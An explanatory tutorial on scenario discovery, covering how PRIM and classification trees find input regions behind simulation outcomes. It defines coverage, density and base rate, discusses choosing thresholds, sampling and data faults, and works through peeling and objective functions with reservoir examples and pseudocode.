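# Scenario discovery with PRIM and classification trees: finding the input conditions behind simulation outcomes

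## What scenario discovery is and the terms it uses

Scenario discovery is a method for finding which inputs to a simulation model lead to an outcome of interest. A typical use is to find the conditions under which a policy costs too much. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert did this in 2010 for a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes* (Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, 2016) later used the same case. The policy's cost depended on the cost of producing biofuel, the supply of cheap biomass, how strongly demand for transport would respond to prices, and half a dozen other things, none of which anyone knew. Scenario discovery describes the conditions under which the cost is too high, in the form "this input is below one value and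 that input is above another", whereas running the model on a best guess for each input gives only a single cost estimate.

In scenario discovery, the analyst runs a model once for each of many combinations of input values and marks every run whose outcome meets some criterion, such as a cost above a limit. A search algorithm then looks for regions of the input space where marked runs are common, and the analyst describes those regions in words that decision-makers can use. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) add an optional last step of repeating the exercise for other outcomes or searching again for further regions. They also note that the method works with any kind of simulation. The search uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works as well with a model of stocks and flows as with one that simulates thousands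 of individual people.

### The terms

The *ensemble* is the full set of runs. An *uncertain factor* is a model input that the analyst varies across the ensemble. The policy usually stays fixed, so that differences between runs come from the uncertain factors. A *case of interest* is a run whose outcome meets the analyst's criterion, which usually means a bad outcome. The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are cases of interest.

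A *box* is a region of input space with a lower and an upper limit on some of the factors. With two factors it is a rectangle and with three a block, and the same definition applies with more. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) gives an invented example with two factors, growth and efficiency. One box holds the runs with growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4. A second holds those with growth between 0.25 and 0.4 and efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9. The limits within a box are joined by "and", since a run must meet all of them, while the boxes in a set are joined by "or", since a run need only fall in one. A box need not restrict every factor, and the unrestricted factors are worth noting because the analyst could describe the cases in the box without them.

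*Mass* is the share of all runs that fall inside the box. Two further measures carry most of the weight in judging it:

coverage = (cases of interest inside the box) ÷ (all cases of interest)

density = (cases of interest inside the box) ÷ (all runs inside the box)

In machine learning, coverage is called recall and density is called precision. The denominator of density is the total number of runs in the box, interesting or not. (In passing, ter Horst and colleagues describe density as the ratio of interesting to uninteresting points, but they use the formula above.) For several boxes, the same formulas apply to all the boxes together, and a run in two overlapping boxes counts once.

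For example, an ensemble might have 100 runs, 20 of them cases of interest, and a box might contain 25 runs, including 15 of those 20. The base rate is 20/100 = 0.20 and the mass is 25/100 = 0.25. Coverage is 15/20 = 0.75 and density is 15/25 = 0.60. The box misses 5 of the 20 cases of interest and includes 10 runs that are not cases of interest.

Is 0.60 a good density? That depends on the base rate. A box around the entire input space has a coverage of 1 and a density equal to the base rate, here 0.20, and takes no skill to find. The box in the example concentrates the cases of interest threefold. Had the base rate been 0.55, the same density would have meant almost nothing. The four quantities are tied together, because the number of cases inside the box is coverage × base rate × the number of runs, and the number of runs inside it is mass × the number of runs. Dividing one by the other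 gives

density = coverage × base rate ÷ mass

which for the example is 0.75 × 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60. The table adds a smaller box, also invented, from the same ensemble.

| Box | Runs inside | Cases of interest inside | Mass | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input space | 100 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The box in the example | 25 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| A smaller box | 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

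Tightening a box tends to raise density and lower coverage, and there is no formula for choosing between the last two rows. Someone who wants a reliable warning sign will prefer the small box, while someone who wants to know about most of the ways a plan can go wrong will prefer the larger one.

*Interpretability*, how easily people can understand and use a region, has no agreed measure. Analysts usually approximate it by counting the restricted factors and the boxes, with fewer being better. Bryant specified it only as "some decreasing function" of the two counts. As a rule of thumb, ter Horst and colleagues pass on Peter Schwartz's 1997 advice to use no more than three or four regions, each covering two or three uncertainties. Counting is a crude approximation, because two limits on quantities that a water manager watches every day may be easier to grasp than one limit on an abstract elasticity,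 even though the single limit scores better.

Scenario discovery mostly uses two search algorithms. The patient rule induction method (PRIM) starts with a box containing every run and repeatedly trims thin slices from it, so that cases of interest make up a growing share of the runs left inside. Classification and regression trees (CART) instead divide the whole space, repeatedly splitting regions in two at some value of a single factor, so that each run lies in exactly one of the resulting regions.

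### Deep uncertainty and the work at RAND

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed the method in response to a problem they had with forecasts. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines *deep uncertainty* as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how things work, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the outcomes. In scenario discovery, disagreement over how to value outcomes mainly affects the criterion for a case of interest, since people with different values will set different thresholds for an unacceptable cost.

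Ordinary decision analysis requires a probability distribution for every input. The analyst uses these distributions to compute the expected result of each option and recommends the best. In *Scenarios Emergent!*, Lempert (2017) says this works well when uncertainty is limited, but warns that when uncertainty is deep, people tend to underestimate it, competing analyses can contribute to gridlock, and misplaced concreteness can blind decision makers to surprises. For example, if two ministries start from different distributions, each can calculate correctly and still give the other no reason to accept its result.

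In 2003, Lempert and colleagues proposed using a computer to generate an ensemble of hundreds to millions of plausible futures. The analyst would then look for a *robust* strategy, one that performs reasonably well compared with its alternatives across a wide range of those futures, instead of looking for the right forecast or the strategy that is optimal for a best guess. Nobody can read a million runs, so analysts needed a way to summarise the ensemble before they could use it in a meeting.

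In *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, Groves and Lempert (2007) studied water management in California. They ran a simulation model many times and used statistical analysis of the results to pick out the few scenarios that mattered most to the managers' choice. In 2008 Lempert, Bryant and Steven Bankes compared PRIM with CART for this task and, according to ter Horst and colleagues, proposed coverage, density and interpretability as the criteria for a good region. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) presented the approach as a participatory one, in which the algorithm produces many candidate regions with different mixes of the three qualities and people choose among them.

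The analysts spread their runs over the ranges of the factors to explore them, and did not claim that every combination was equally likely. A density of 0.60 therefore means that the policy costs too much in 60% of the sampled combinations in the box, not that it has a 60% chance of costing too much if the world ends up there. The base rate is even less of a forecast. Suppose somebody widens the range of one factor in the example above, and this adds 100 harmless runs, all outside the box. The base rate halves to 0.10, although nothing about the world has changed. The box keeps its coverage of 0.75 and its density of 0.60, which is one reason to report the box and not just the base rate.

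### Scenarios chosen before the analysis

Scenarios are much older than scenario discovery. Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017), in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research*, trace them to the decades after the Second World War, when Herman Kahn, also at RAND, described possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them. Gaston Berger developed similar methods in France, and in the 1960s the oil company Shell and other large firms began using scenarios. In a common version, a group of experts lists the forces that might shape the future, agrees on the two or three that seem most important, and writes a story for each combination of high and low values before any modelling is done.

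Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen object to reducing a long list of uncertain factors to a few drivers at the outset, because this discards combinations of factors before anyone has seen their effects. For example, a group planning a reservoir might choose economic growth and climate as its two drivers and write four careful stories about them. If the plan fails only when a moderate drought coincides with a delay in building a pipeline, all four stories may miss the failure because the group had already dropped the pipeline from its list. In scenario discovery, analysts first run the model over all the factors and then use the outcomes to reduce their number, so they can find out whether the pipeline matters before deciding to drop it.

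Another argument for scenario discovery is political. Groups with opposed interests have trouble agreeing on which drivers are important, and Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen see an advantage in showing which factors affect the decision instead of trying to reconcile everyone's view of the world. According to the university lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025), scenarios written by hand can still work well for a small group of clients with strong ties to the people who develop them, but they work less well when there are many factions and many large uncertainties.

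There is only modest evidence that computed scenarios serve their users better than qualitative ones. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, interviewed experts about both kinds. The experts found the qualitative scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping a problem. They thought the computed ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing among them. These impressions do not establish that anybody made better decisions. Lempert also cites a 2017 experiment by Gong and colleagues, in which participants managed a fishery with the help of a decision tool. Those whose tool showed scenarios chose robust strategies more often than those whose tool showed forecasts. That comparison has no direct bearing on whether an algorithm or a committee should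 pick the scenarios.

The computed version also requires judgement. Someone has to decide which factors the model contains and how far each may vary, and a factor left out of the model cannot appear in any box. If the reservoir model has no pipeline in it, running it more times will not show how a pipeline affects the outcome.

### Its place in robust decision making

Scenario discovery began as one step in *robust decision making*, RAND's name for testing plans against many futures. Lempert describes robust decision making as running the analysis backwards. The conventional sequence is to agree on assumptions about the future, find the best decision, and then check how sensitive it is to the assumptions. Robust decision making begins with a proposed plan, and the participants have to agree only on what to do, not on what the future will bring. The analysts frame the decision with the participants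 and run the plan through many futures. Scenario discovery then finds the conditions under which the plan fails, and these conditions become the scenarios. The participants use the scenarios to compare the trade-offs among possible responses, then revise the plan or devise a new one and repeat the process.

Lempert's main example is a study of the Colorado River published in 2012. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency responsible for much of the water supply in the American West, ran its river models over 24,000 futures that combined different climate projections, levels of demand and political responses to a crisis. The map of the results is organised by the river's average flow over fifty years and its flow in the driest eight-year period. The futures are grouped by the size of the response they would require, from business as usual to "transformative" measures.

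That study returns to probabilities at the end, with a second map. Its axes are the probabilities of the business-as-usual and transformative scenarios, and it shows which policy each pair of probabilities would favour. People who disagree about the risk of drought can use the map to see whether their disagreement is large enough to change the decision, and in some parts of the map it is not.

Scenario discovery can also be used when there is no plan to test. It needs only a model with uncertain inputs and a rule for marking outcomes, and ter Horst and colleagues list applications in health systems, tourism, logistics and climate adaptation. It also suits models of AI takeoff, the passage from AI that automates much of AI research to AI far beyond human ability. Modelers must assign values to parameters that nobody has measured well, and the outcome is how many months or years the passage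 takes. But without a plan that can fail, there is no budget or water target to determine which runs count as cases of interest, so the analyst has to find another basis for choosing them.

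## Preparing the runs and deciding which outcomes count

Before deciding which runs count, the analyst builds an ensemble of them, starting with a list of uncertain factors and a range for each. Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, varied 14 factors in a model of the upper Colorado River. Eight concern climate and flow, including how much earlier the snow melts (0 to 60 days) and the average flows in dry and in wet years. Three scale the demand for water from farms, from towns and industry, and from users across the mountains, each from 0.5 to 1.5 times its present level. The other three are reservoir capacity and two yes-or-no factors, one of which is whether an old power plant with a senior claim on the river keeps running.

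They deliberately made the ranges wide, so that the simulated flows were both wetter and drier than those in the historical record and the available climate projections. For a first pass, ranges that are too wide are safer than ranges that are too narrow. A reader can dismiss a box that describes implausible conditions, but no search could have found that the timing of snowmelt matters if it had shifted by no more than two days in any run.

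A grid with only three values for each of 14 factors would take almost 4.8 million runs. The usual alternative is Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are combinations to run, draws one value from each slice, and matches the values of different factors at random. Hadjimichael and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations this way. Because river flow also varies by chance, they ran each combination with ten 105-year flow sequences.

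The ranges can affect the answer even when every one of them is defensible. Julianne Quinn and colleagues tested this on the same river in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* (2020). They compared a sample centred on recent history, one based on climate projections, one based on reconstructions of ancient flows, and a wide one that spanned the other three. The most important factors and the ranking of water users by robustness both differed between samples. They used sensitivity analysis, which measures how much of the variation in an output comes from each input, but a search for boxes would also depend on the ranges because it would start from the same runs. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, concludes that there is no strictly neutral way to explore such problems and that analysts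 should vary the experimental design too. If the model runs quickly, a second ensemble with different ranges is worth running.

### Marking the cases of interest

A run may produce dozens of time series, which the analyst has to reduce to a single yes or no. The documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for exploring transport models, requires that the rule for doing this be computable for every run from the inputs and outputs and give a result that is either true or false.

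The simplest rule is a threshold on one output, often its value at the end of the run. This works well when a budget or a legal limit sets the number. Hadjimichael and colleagues had no such limit for hundreds of separate water users, so they based their thresholds on the shortages each user had already experienced. They counted a combination of factors as a success if at least half of its ten flow sequences met the threshold. In a model with random elements, this required share is a second threshold that is easier to overlook.

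An analyst can also set thresholds on several outputs. Joining them with "and" selects only the runs that are bad on every output, and there may be very few of these. Joining them with "or" is riskier because it can put unrelated failures under one label. For example, if a plan can fail by costing too much or by delivering too little water, the two failures may come from opposite corners of the input space, and a single box around both would not describe either one. It is usually better to label each kind of failure separately and run a search for each.

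A percentile rule marks a fixed share of runs, such as the worst 10%. This sets the base rate in advance and lets the analyst compare models whose outputs are on different scales. But the rule marks the worst tenth even when every outcome in the ensemble is harmless. A run's label also depends on the input ranges. If the analyst widens them to include harsher conditions, a run can drop out of the worst tenth even though its own outcome hasn't changed.

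### Labels based on the shape of a time path

A threshold at one date can group runs that have little in common. Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, gives the example of two outputs, a constant and a sine curve that oscillates around it. A rule based on the mean groups them, while one based on the maximum separates them. Whether a rule based on one time step separates them depends on which step the analyst picks.

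Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020), in *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, proposed grouping runs by the similarity of their whole time paths and then searching for the inputs behind each group. Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, extended this to two outputs at once. They ran a model of a fictional protest movement 1,000 times, varying 20 uncertain factors, and recorded the number of protests and the number of experienced protesters. They put both outputs on a common scale and measured the distance between paths with dynamic time warping, which allows one path to stretch or shift in time to match another. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the runs into five groups, and ran PRIM once for each group, treating that group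 as the cases of interest. A single classification tree can also handle several groups at once.

In the group named "Waves", protest surges, almost dies out and comes back as strong as before. In "Flickering", it repeatedly gains and loses momentum at a lower level. Both have days with few protests, so a threshold on the count for one such day could give them the same label. Yet their boxes do not overlap on the factor that sets how abruptly the public mood turns tense, since the box for "Waves" starts at 5.25 and the one for "Flickering" ends at 3.71.

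Clustering leaves some subjective judgement in the labelling, although Steinmann's thesis presents it as a way to remove such judgement. In the protest study, the analysts chose the distance measure, the stretch of time to compare, and the number of groups, which they based partly on how the later steps turned out. A group of similar paths may also include paths on both sides of the limit that a decision-maker cares about. Clustering suits questions about how something unfolds, such as whether a crisis returns, and a plain threshold is better when there is a hard limit.

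### Moving the threshold

Suppose a reservoir model has two factors: a drought that lasts a whole number of months from 1 to 10, and a pipeline that is either on time or late. The analyst runs each of the 20 combinations once. The number of days without water equals the drought's length in months, plus 10 if the drought lasts at least 7 months and the pipeline is late.

With a threshold of more than 5 days, the cases of interest are the 10 runs with at least 6 months of drought. The base rate is 0.50, and the box restricts only the drought. With a threshold of more than 12 days, only the 4 runs with at least 7 months of drought and a late pipeline qualify. The base rate falls to 0.20, and the box restricts both factors. An analyst who had searched only at 5 days would have reported that the pipeline makes no difference.

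Changing the definition of failure also changed which factors mattered most for a farm on the Colorado, one of the water users that Hadjimichael and colleagues examined. The farm's water right is neither old nor new, and older rights get their water first. Under one rule, the farm failed if it was short by at least 10% of its demand in more than 80% of years. It failed in 84% of the sampled futures, and the most important factor was the timing of snowmelt, followed by the average flow in wet years. Under another rule, it failed if it was short by at least 80% of its demand in more than 20% of years. It then failed in 48% of futures, and the most important factor was the flow in dry years, followed by the timing of snowmelt. This makes physical sense because very large shortages typically come in dry years.

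The effect varied between users. For one diversion that carries water across the mountains, demand for that water ranked first under both rules the team tried, and only the second factor changed. For the farm with the largest entitlement, the share of futures that counted as failures hardly depended on the threshold. The team used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of success from the factor values, rather than PRIM or CART. It also kept only the top two factors each time, so a small change in predictive power could have swapped second and third place. But the farm's leading factor changed too, and that change came from the labels, which any search algorithm has to use.

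An analyst should therefore repeat the search at several thresholds, as the OSeMOSYS-RDM user guide *PRIM Analysis* also advises for energy models. This requires no new simulations, since only the labels change. Three to five thresholds across the range that people would seriously defend are usually enough, and the analyst should report the base rate and the restricted factors for each. A factor that appears at every threshold is a safer finding than one that appears at only one. A factor that appears only at the severe end, as the pipeline does, may still separate disastrous outcomes from bad ones.

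When most runs are cases of interest, it helps to search for the other runs instead. The farm fails in 84% of runs, so even a box containing only failures would raise their density by a factor of just 1.19. Describing the 16% of futures in which the farm succeeds would be more informative.

### What density means under each kind of sample

Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, written with Klemens Böhm, gives a formula for the average outcome in a region. With outcomes marked 1 or 0, this average is the quantity that density estimates:

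density of box b = ∫_b f(x) p(x) dx ÷ ∫_b p(x) dx

Here x is a combination of factor values, f(x) is 1 for a case of interest and 0 otherwise, and p(x) is the distribution from which the analyst draws the combinations. If the analyst draws evenly from the ranges, as in most ensembles, p(x) is constant and cancels out. Density is then the share of runs in the box that are cases of interest, and it estimates the fraction of the box's volume that those cases fill. If p(x) represents someone's beliefs about the real values, the same ratio is the conditional probability of a case of interest, given that the real values fall inside the box. This probability holds only for people who accept both the distribution and the model.

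Whether draws are even depends on the scale. If a factor ranges from 1 to 100, even draws put about 9% of the runs below 10, while even draws of its logarithm put half of them there. Hadjimichael and colleagues varied the average dry-year flow by multiplying its logarithm by between 0.98 and 1.02, which multiplies the volume of water by roughly 0.73 to 1.37. Drawing evenly from those volumes would have produced a somewhat different ensemble and, in general, somewhat different densities.

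A factor can change a box's density even if the box doesn't restrict it. For example, a box in a larger reservoir ensemble might restrict only the length of the drought and contain 40 runs. The pipeline is late in 20 of these runs, 18 of which are cases of interest, and on time in the other 20, 6 of which are cases of interest. The density is 24/40 = 0.60. The table gives the density under other beliefs about the pipeline, assuming that the drought doesn't affect whether the pipeline is late.

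| Chance of a late pipeline | Calculation | Density |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the sample | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 | 0.84 |

All three rows use the same box and the same runs. Anyone who reads the 0.60 as a probability is assuming, perhaps without noticing, 50-50 odds for the pipeline.

The general method gives each run a weight equal to its probability under the belief divided by its probability under the sampling scheme, then computes density and coverage from sums of weights instead of counts. The weights are also necessary when an analyst has added runs in a troublesome region of the input space, because the unweighted density of the pooled runs partly reflects where the analyst chose to sample. If every run in the box is a case of interest, the density stays at 1 under any weights, which is one advantage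 of small, pure boxes.

### Faults in the data

Some faults mislead PRIM and CART alike, and neither algorithm gives any warning of them.

When inputs are correlated, the box may limit a factor that doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose economic growth and electricity demand rise together in the sample, but only demand affects the outcome. A limit on growth then captures nearly the same runs as a limit on demand, and a difference of two or three runs can determine which of them ends up in the box. Hadjimichael and colleagues avoided this by drawing their factors independently, although they thought the real quantities were probably correlated. This produced some impossible combinations. In about 6% of their samples, the average flow was higher in dry years than in wet years, and they had to swap the two labels before the analysis. For irrigation, which rises when the river is low, they used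 each year's simulated flow to calculate how far demand departed from its average. Where possible, it is better to handle dependence this way, inside the model, and keep the input factors independent. If the inputs have to be correlated, for example because they come from a statistical fit, the analyst should check the correlations first and treat a closely linked pair as one factor when describing the box.

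Failed runs are easy to overlook because many scripts leave them out of the results file. Simulations tend to crash at extreme input values, where bad outcomes also tend to occur. Suppose a region holds 100 runs, of which 60 would have been cases of interest, and 30 of those 60 crash. The surviving runs give a density of 30/70, or 0.43, instead of the true 0.60, and the algorithm may miss the region. The analyst should compare the number of runs planned with the number in the file. A separate search with the failures marked as cases of interest is also worthwhile, because it shows where the model breaks down.

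A third fault is to leave a derived output among the inputs. If the table still has a column for total cost, and the label is "cost above the limit", the algorithm will find a box with one restriction, a coverage of 1 and a density of 1. Most people would notice this error, but an intermediate quantity, such as a fuel price that the model calculates, is easier to miss because it looks like a cause and gives a plausible box. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for a software library that includes both algorithms, avoids this by passing only the nine columns of the experimental design to the search and keeping the label separate.

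The same tutorial shows what can happen when few cases of interest remain. It uses Bryant and Lempert's renewable energy data, in which 89 of 882 runs are cases of interest. The first box contains 68 of them, leaving 21 among the remaining 787 runs. A second search finds no box that meets its minimum standard. The output would be the same whether there is no second set of conditions to find or 21 cases are too few to reveal one.

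A small number of cases does not always produce a poor box. In the protest study, the box for the smallest group, with 70 runs, had a density of only 0.27, but the box for the next smallest, with 82, reached 0.76. The shape of the region evidently matters as well as the count, though Arzamasov found that PRIM's boxes are also partly random when there are few runs. To get more cases, the analyst can run more simulations or lower the threshold, though lowering the threshold changes the question. At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 runs yield about 20 cases of interest and 5,000 yield about 100.

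## Finding a region with PRIM

PRIM comes from *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data* (Friedman and Fisher, 1999), a statistics paper on finding regions where the average output is much higher than it is overall. Friedman and Fisher wanted regions that simple rules could describe, and they applied the method to scientific and commercial databases. PRIM works unchanged on simulation runs labelled 1 or 0, because the average label in a region is the region's density.

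The search begins with a box around all the runs and shrinks it one slice at a time, a process called *peeling*. At each step, the algorithm lists every slice it could remove. For a numerical factor, the candidates are the runs with the lowest values and the runs with the highest. For a categorical factor, such as a choice among six growth scenarios, each category still in the box is a candidate. The algorithm scores the candidates, removes the best one, and repeats this with the smaller box. It stops when the next removal would take the box below a minimum mass. The successive boxes form the *peeling trajectory*.

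The reservoir model from the previous section, with its 20 runs, is small enough to work through by hand. At the threshold of 12 days, the cases of interest are the 4 runs with a late pipeline and at least 7 months of drought. At the first step there are four candidates:

- Removing the two runs with a 1-month drought leaves 4 cases among 18 runs, a density of 0.22.
- Removing the two runs with a 10-month drought leaves 3 cases among 18 runs, a density of 0.17.
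- Removing the category "late" leaves no cases at all.
- Removing the category "on time" leaves 4 cases among 10 runs, a density of 0.40.

If the score is the density of the new box, the algorithm removes "on time". After that it can restrict only the drought length, and removing the shortest remaining drought each time gives the highest score.

| Step | Slice removed | Runs left | Cases of interest left | Density |
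|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | pipeline on time | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | drought of 1 month | 9 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | drought of 2 months | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 | drought of 3 months | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 5 | drought of 4 months | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 6 | drought of 5 months | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 7 | drought of 6 months | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The box at step 7 correctly specifies a late pipeline and a drought of at least 7 months. In a real ensemble, the cases of interest are rarely arranged so neatly, and the analyst has to choose a box from the trajectory.

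### The full algorithm

After peeling, the main part of PRIM, *pasting* puts slices back where that helps, and *covering* repeats the whole search on the runs outside the first box. The pseudocode below follows Kwakkel's *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.prim*, which adapts PRIM to scenario discovery.

```
remaining = all runs
boxes     = empty list

repeat:
    box        = limits that contain every run in remaining
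    trajectory = [box]

    # Peeling
    repeat:
        candidates = empty list
        for each factor:
            if numerical:
                add the box without its lowest slice
                add the box without its highest slice
            if categorical, with 2 or more categories in the box:
                for each category:
                    add the box without that category
        best = candidate with the highest score
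               (in a tie, the one that restricts fewest factors)
        if best is below the minimum mass, or its score is not above 0:
            leave this loop
        box = best
        add box to trajectory

    # Pasting
    repeat:
        candidates = the box extended by one slice or category,
                     for each factor that it restricts
        best = candidate with the highest score
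        if best does not have a higher density than box:
            leave this loop
        box = best
        add box to trajectory

    chosen = the box that the analyst picks from trajectory
    if chosen is not good enough:
        stop
    add chosen to boxes
    remove the runs in chosen from remaining
```

For a continuous factor, a slice is a fixed share of the runs still in the box, usually 5% or 10%. When an integer factor, such as the months of drought, can't be cut that finely, the code removes all the runs that share one value.

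Pasting is useful because a later cut can make an earlier one unnecessary. As Ott and Hapfelmeier explain in *Nonparametric Subgroup Identification by PRIM and CART* (2017), each limit is the best choice only given the cuts the algorithm has already made. For example, suppose the algorithm removes 20 runs with low growth early on because only 4 of them are cases of interest, and later restricts the box to high demand. Of those 20 runs, 5 have high demand, including all 4 cases. If the box now has 28 cases among 40 runs, its density is 0.70. Putting the 5 runs back gives 32 cases among 45 runs, which raises the density to 0.71 and also increases coverage.

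Pasting seems to help little in practice. *REDS* (2019), which presents a variant of PRIM for scenario discovery, leaves pasting out and reports that this made no significant difference to its results. The rule for accepting a paste varies. Kwakkel's code requires a higher density, so it never extends a box that has already reached a density of 1, even if there are more cases of interest just outside. The version in *REDS* accepts any extension that does not lower the density, and Ott and Hapfelmeier mention that pasting can continue for a few steps after the density falls, in case it recovers.

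Covering is for ensembles in which the cases of interest arise in more than one way. The algorithm sets aside the runs in the first box and repeats the search on the rest. The second box therefore describes only runs that the first one missed, and its density is calculated from those runs alone. Ott and Hapfelmeier compare the result to a list read from the top, in which a new case belongs to the first box that contains it.

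The EMA Workbench documentation for *prim* describes another procedure, credited to Guivarch and colleagues. The algorithm keeps the runs from the first box in the data but relabels them as not of interest. Any relabelled runs that fall inside the second box lower its density, so the search tends to keep the two boxes apart, which makes them easier to present as separate scenarios.

The analyst has to decide when to stop looking for more boxes. Ott and Hapfelmeier suggest stopping when a new box is too small or its average is too low, or after a preset number of boxes. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies for Survival Bump Hunting using Recursive Peeling Methods* (Dazard, Choe and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule that ends the search when the average in a new box is below the average for all the data. This rule is very lenient for scenario discovery, since it would accept a box with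 a density only just above the base rate.

### The peeling fraction and the minimum mass

The *peeling fraction*, written α, is the share of the runs in the current box that one slice contains. After k peels, the share of all runs still in the box is (1 − α)^k. If the minimum mass is m, the number of peels the algorithm can make is therefore at most

k = ln m ÷ ln(1 − α)

rounded down. The table gives the result for a minimum mass of 5%, along with the figure for a method that halves the data at every step.

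| Share removed at each step | Calculation | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 | 58 |
| 10% | ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.90 | 28 |
| 50% | ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.50 | 4 |

The method is called "patient" because each step removes only 5% of the runs in the box. Friedman and Fisher contrast this with the "greedy" strategy of most rule-finding methods, which take as much as they can at each step, and the "semi-greedy" strategy of trees such as CART. With 58 steps, the search can adjust the limits on many factors a little at a time, and many later steps can make up for a poor choice. If each step halved the box instead, there would be almost nothing left to divide after four steps, so one poor choice could ruin the result.

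If the fraction is very small, each slice contains too few runs to judge. In an ensemble of 200 runs, a 5% slice first contains 10 runs. When the box is down to 40 runs, the slice contains 2, and whether those 2 are cases of interest may be luck. Ott and Hapfelmeier give 0.05 to 0.10 as the usual range for this reason. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) adds that analysts generally prefer small values, but that these can lead the algorithm to cut off the ends of a factor's range when the box should have kept all of it.

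No peeling fraction is best for every ensemble, and the easiest precaution is to try several. In one example, Ott and Hapfelmeier ran the search with fractions of 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, each time on the original data and on ten random resamples of it. They pooled all the boxes and discarded any that another box beat on both size and average outcome. Peeling is fast compared with running most simulation models, so the extra searches add little time.

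The minimum mass guards against boxes so small that they describe only noise. When cases of interest are rare, it also limits the density that the search can reach. Density equals coverage × base rate ÷ mass, and coverage cannot exceed 1, so no box can have a density above the base rate divided by the minimum mass. With a base rate of 2% and a minimum mass of 5%, that limit is 0.40. An analyst who got a density of 0.38 might conclude that the inputs explain the outcome poorly, even though the box is almost as good as the settings allow. The remedy is to lower the minimum mass, and to run more simulations if the box would then contain only a handful of runs.

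By default, EMA Workbench sets the peeling fraction, pasting fraction and minimum mass to 0.05. The manual for an R package, R-universe's *Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM)*, says that the package's defaults for all three come from Friedman and Fisher.

### Scoring the slices

The rule for choosing the best slice to remove is called the *objective function*. Friedman and Fisher proposed three. Here, n is the number of runs in the current box and d is its density, and n′ and d′ are the same quantities after removing a slice.

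- *Highest density*: d′
- *Gain per run*: (d′ − d) ÷ (n − n′)
- *Weighted gain*: n′ × (d′ − d) ÷ (n − n′)

The first function uses only the density of the new box. Gain per run divides the increase in density by the number of runs the algorithm removes, and weighted gain multiplies the result by the number of runs that remain.

Suppose a box contains 200 runs, 40 of them cases of interest, so its density is 0.200. The algorithm can either drop a category of 80 runs, 6 of them cases of interest, or peel a slice of 20 runs with none.

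| | Drop the category | Peel the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Runs removed | 80 | 20 |
| Cases of interest removed | 6 | 0 |
| Runs left | 120 | 180 |
| Highest density | **0.283** | 0.222 |
| Gain per run | 0.00104 | **0.00111** |
| Weighted gain | 0.125 | **0.200** |

PRIM would remove the category if it used the highest-density function, and the slice if it used either of the other two. Removing the slice first seems better because it doesn't reduce coverage, and the algorithm can still remove the category later. Removing the category first would lose 6 of the 40 cases of interest and 40% of the runs in a single step, which goes against PRIM's patient approach of removing few runs at a time.

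The highest-density rule favors removing the category mainly because the category contains many runs. A slice of a continuous factor always contains the same small share of the runs, but a category can contain any share, commonly half when the factor has two categories. Removing that many runs can raise the density a lot even if cases of interest are only slightly less common among them than among the rest.

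The cases of interest in the old box are those in the slice plus those in the new box, so weighted gain equals the density of the old box minus the density of the slice. In the example, the category has a density of 6/80, or 0.075, so its weighted gain is 0.200 − 0.075 = 0.125, as in the table. Maximizing weighted gain therefore always removes the slice with the lowest density, whatever its size. Gain per run is the same difference divided by the number of runs left, which gives some advantage to large slices. If the category had 5 cases of interest instead of 6, its gain per run would be 0.00115, and maximizing gain per run would remove the category instead of the slice. Maximizing weighted gain would still remove the slice.

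When all the slices are the same size, the three functions rank them identically, so the choice of function should matter only when the factors are of different types. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen found this when they tested the functions on three ensembles.

The first was the set of 882 runs on renewable energy policy, in which all nine factors are continuous. Highest density and gain per run gave the same coverage and density along almost the whole trajectory, until the density reached 1, where gain per run stopped and highest density kept going. In the reservoir example, every run in the box at step 7 is a case of interest, so no removal can produce a gain and gain per run stops. Under highest density the score is the density itself, which is still 1, so the algorithm keeps removing runs until it reaches the minimum mass. With a minimum of 5% it would end with a single run and a coverage of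 0.25. In practice, this would matter only to an analyst who took the last box without looking at the whole trajectory.

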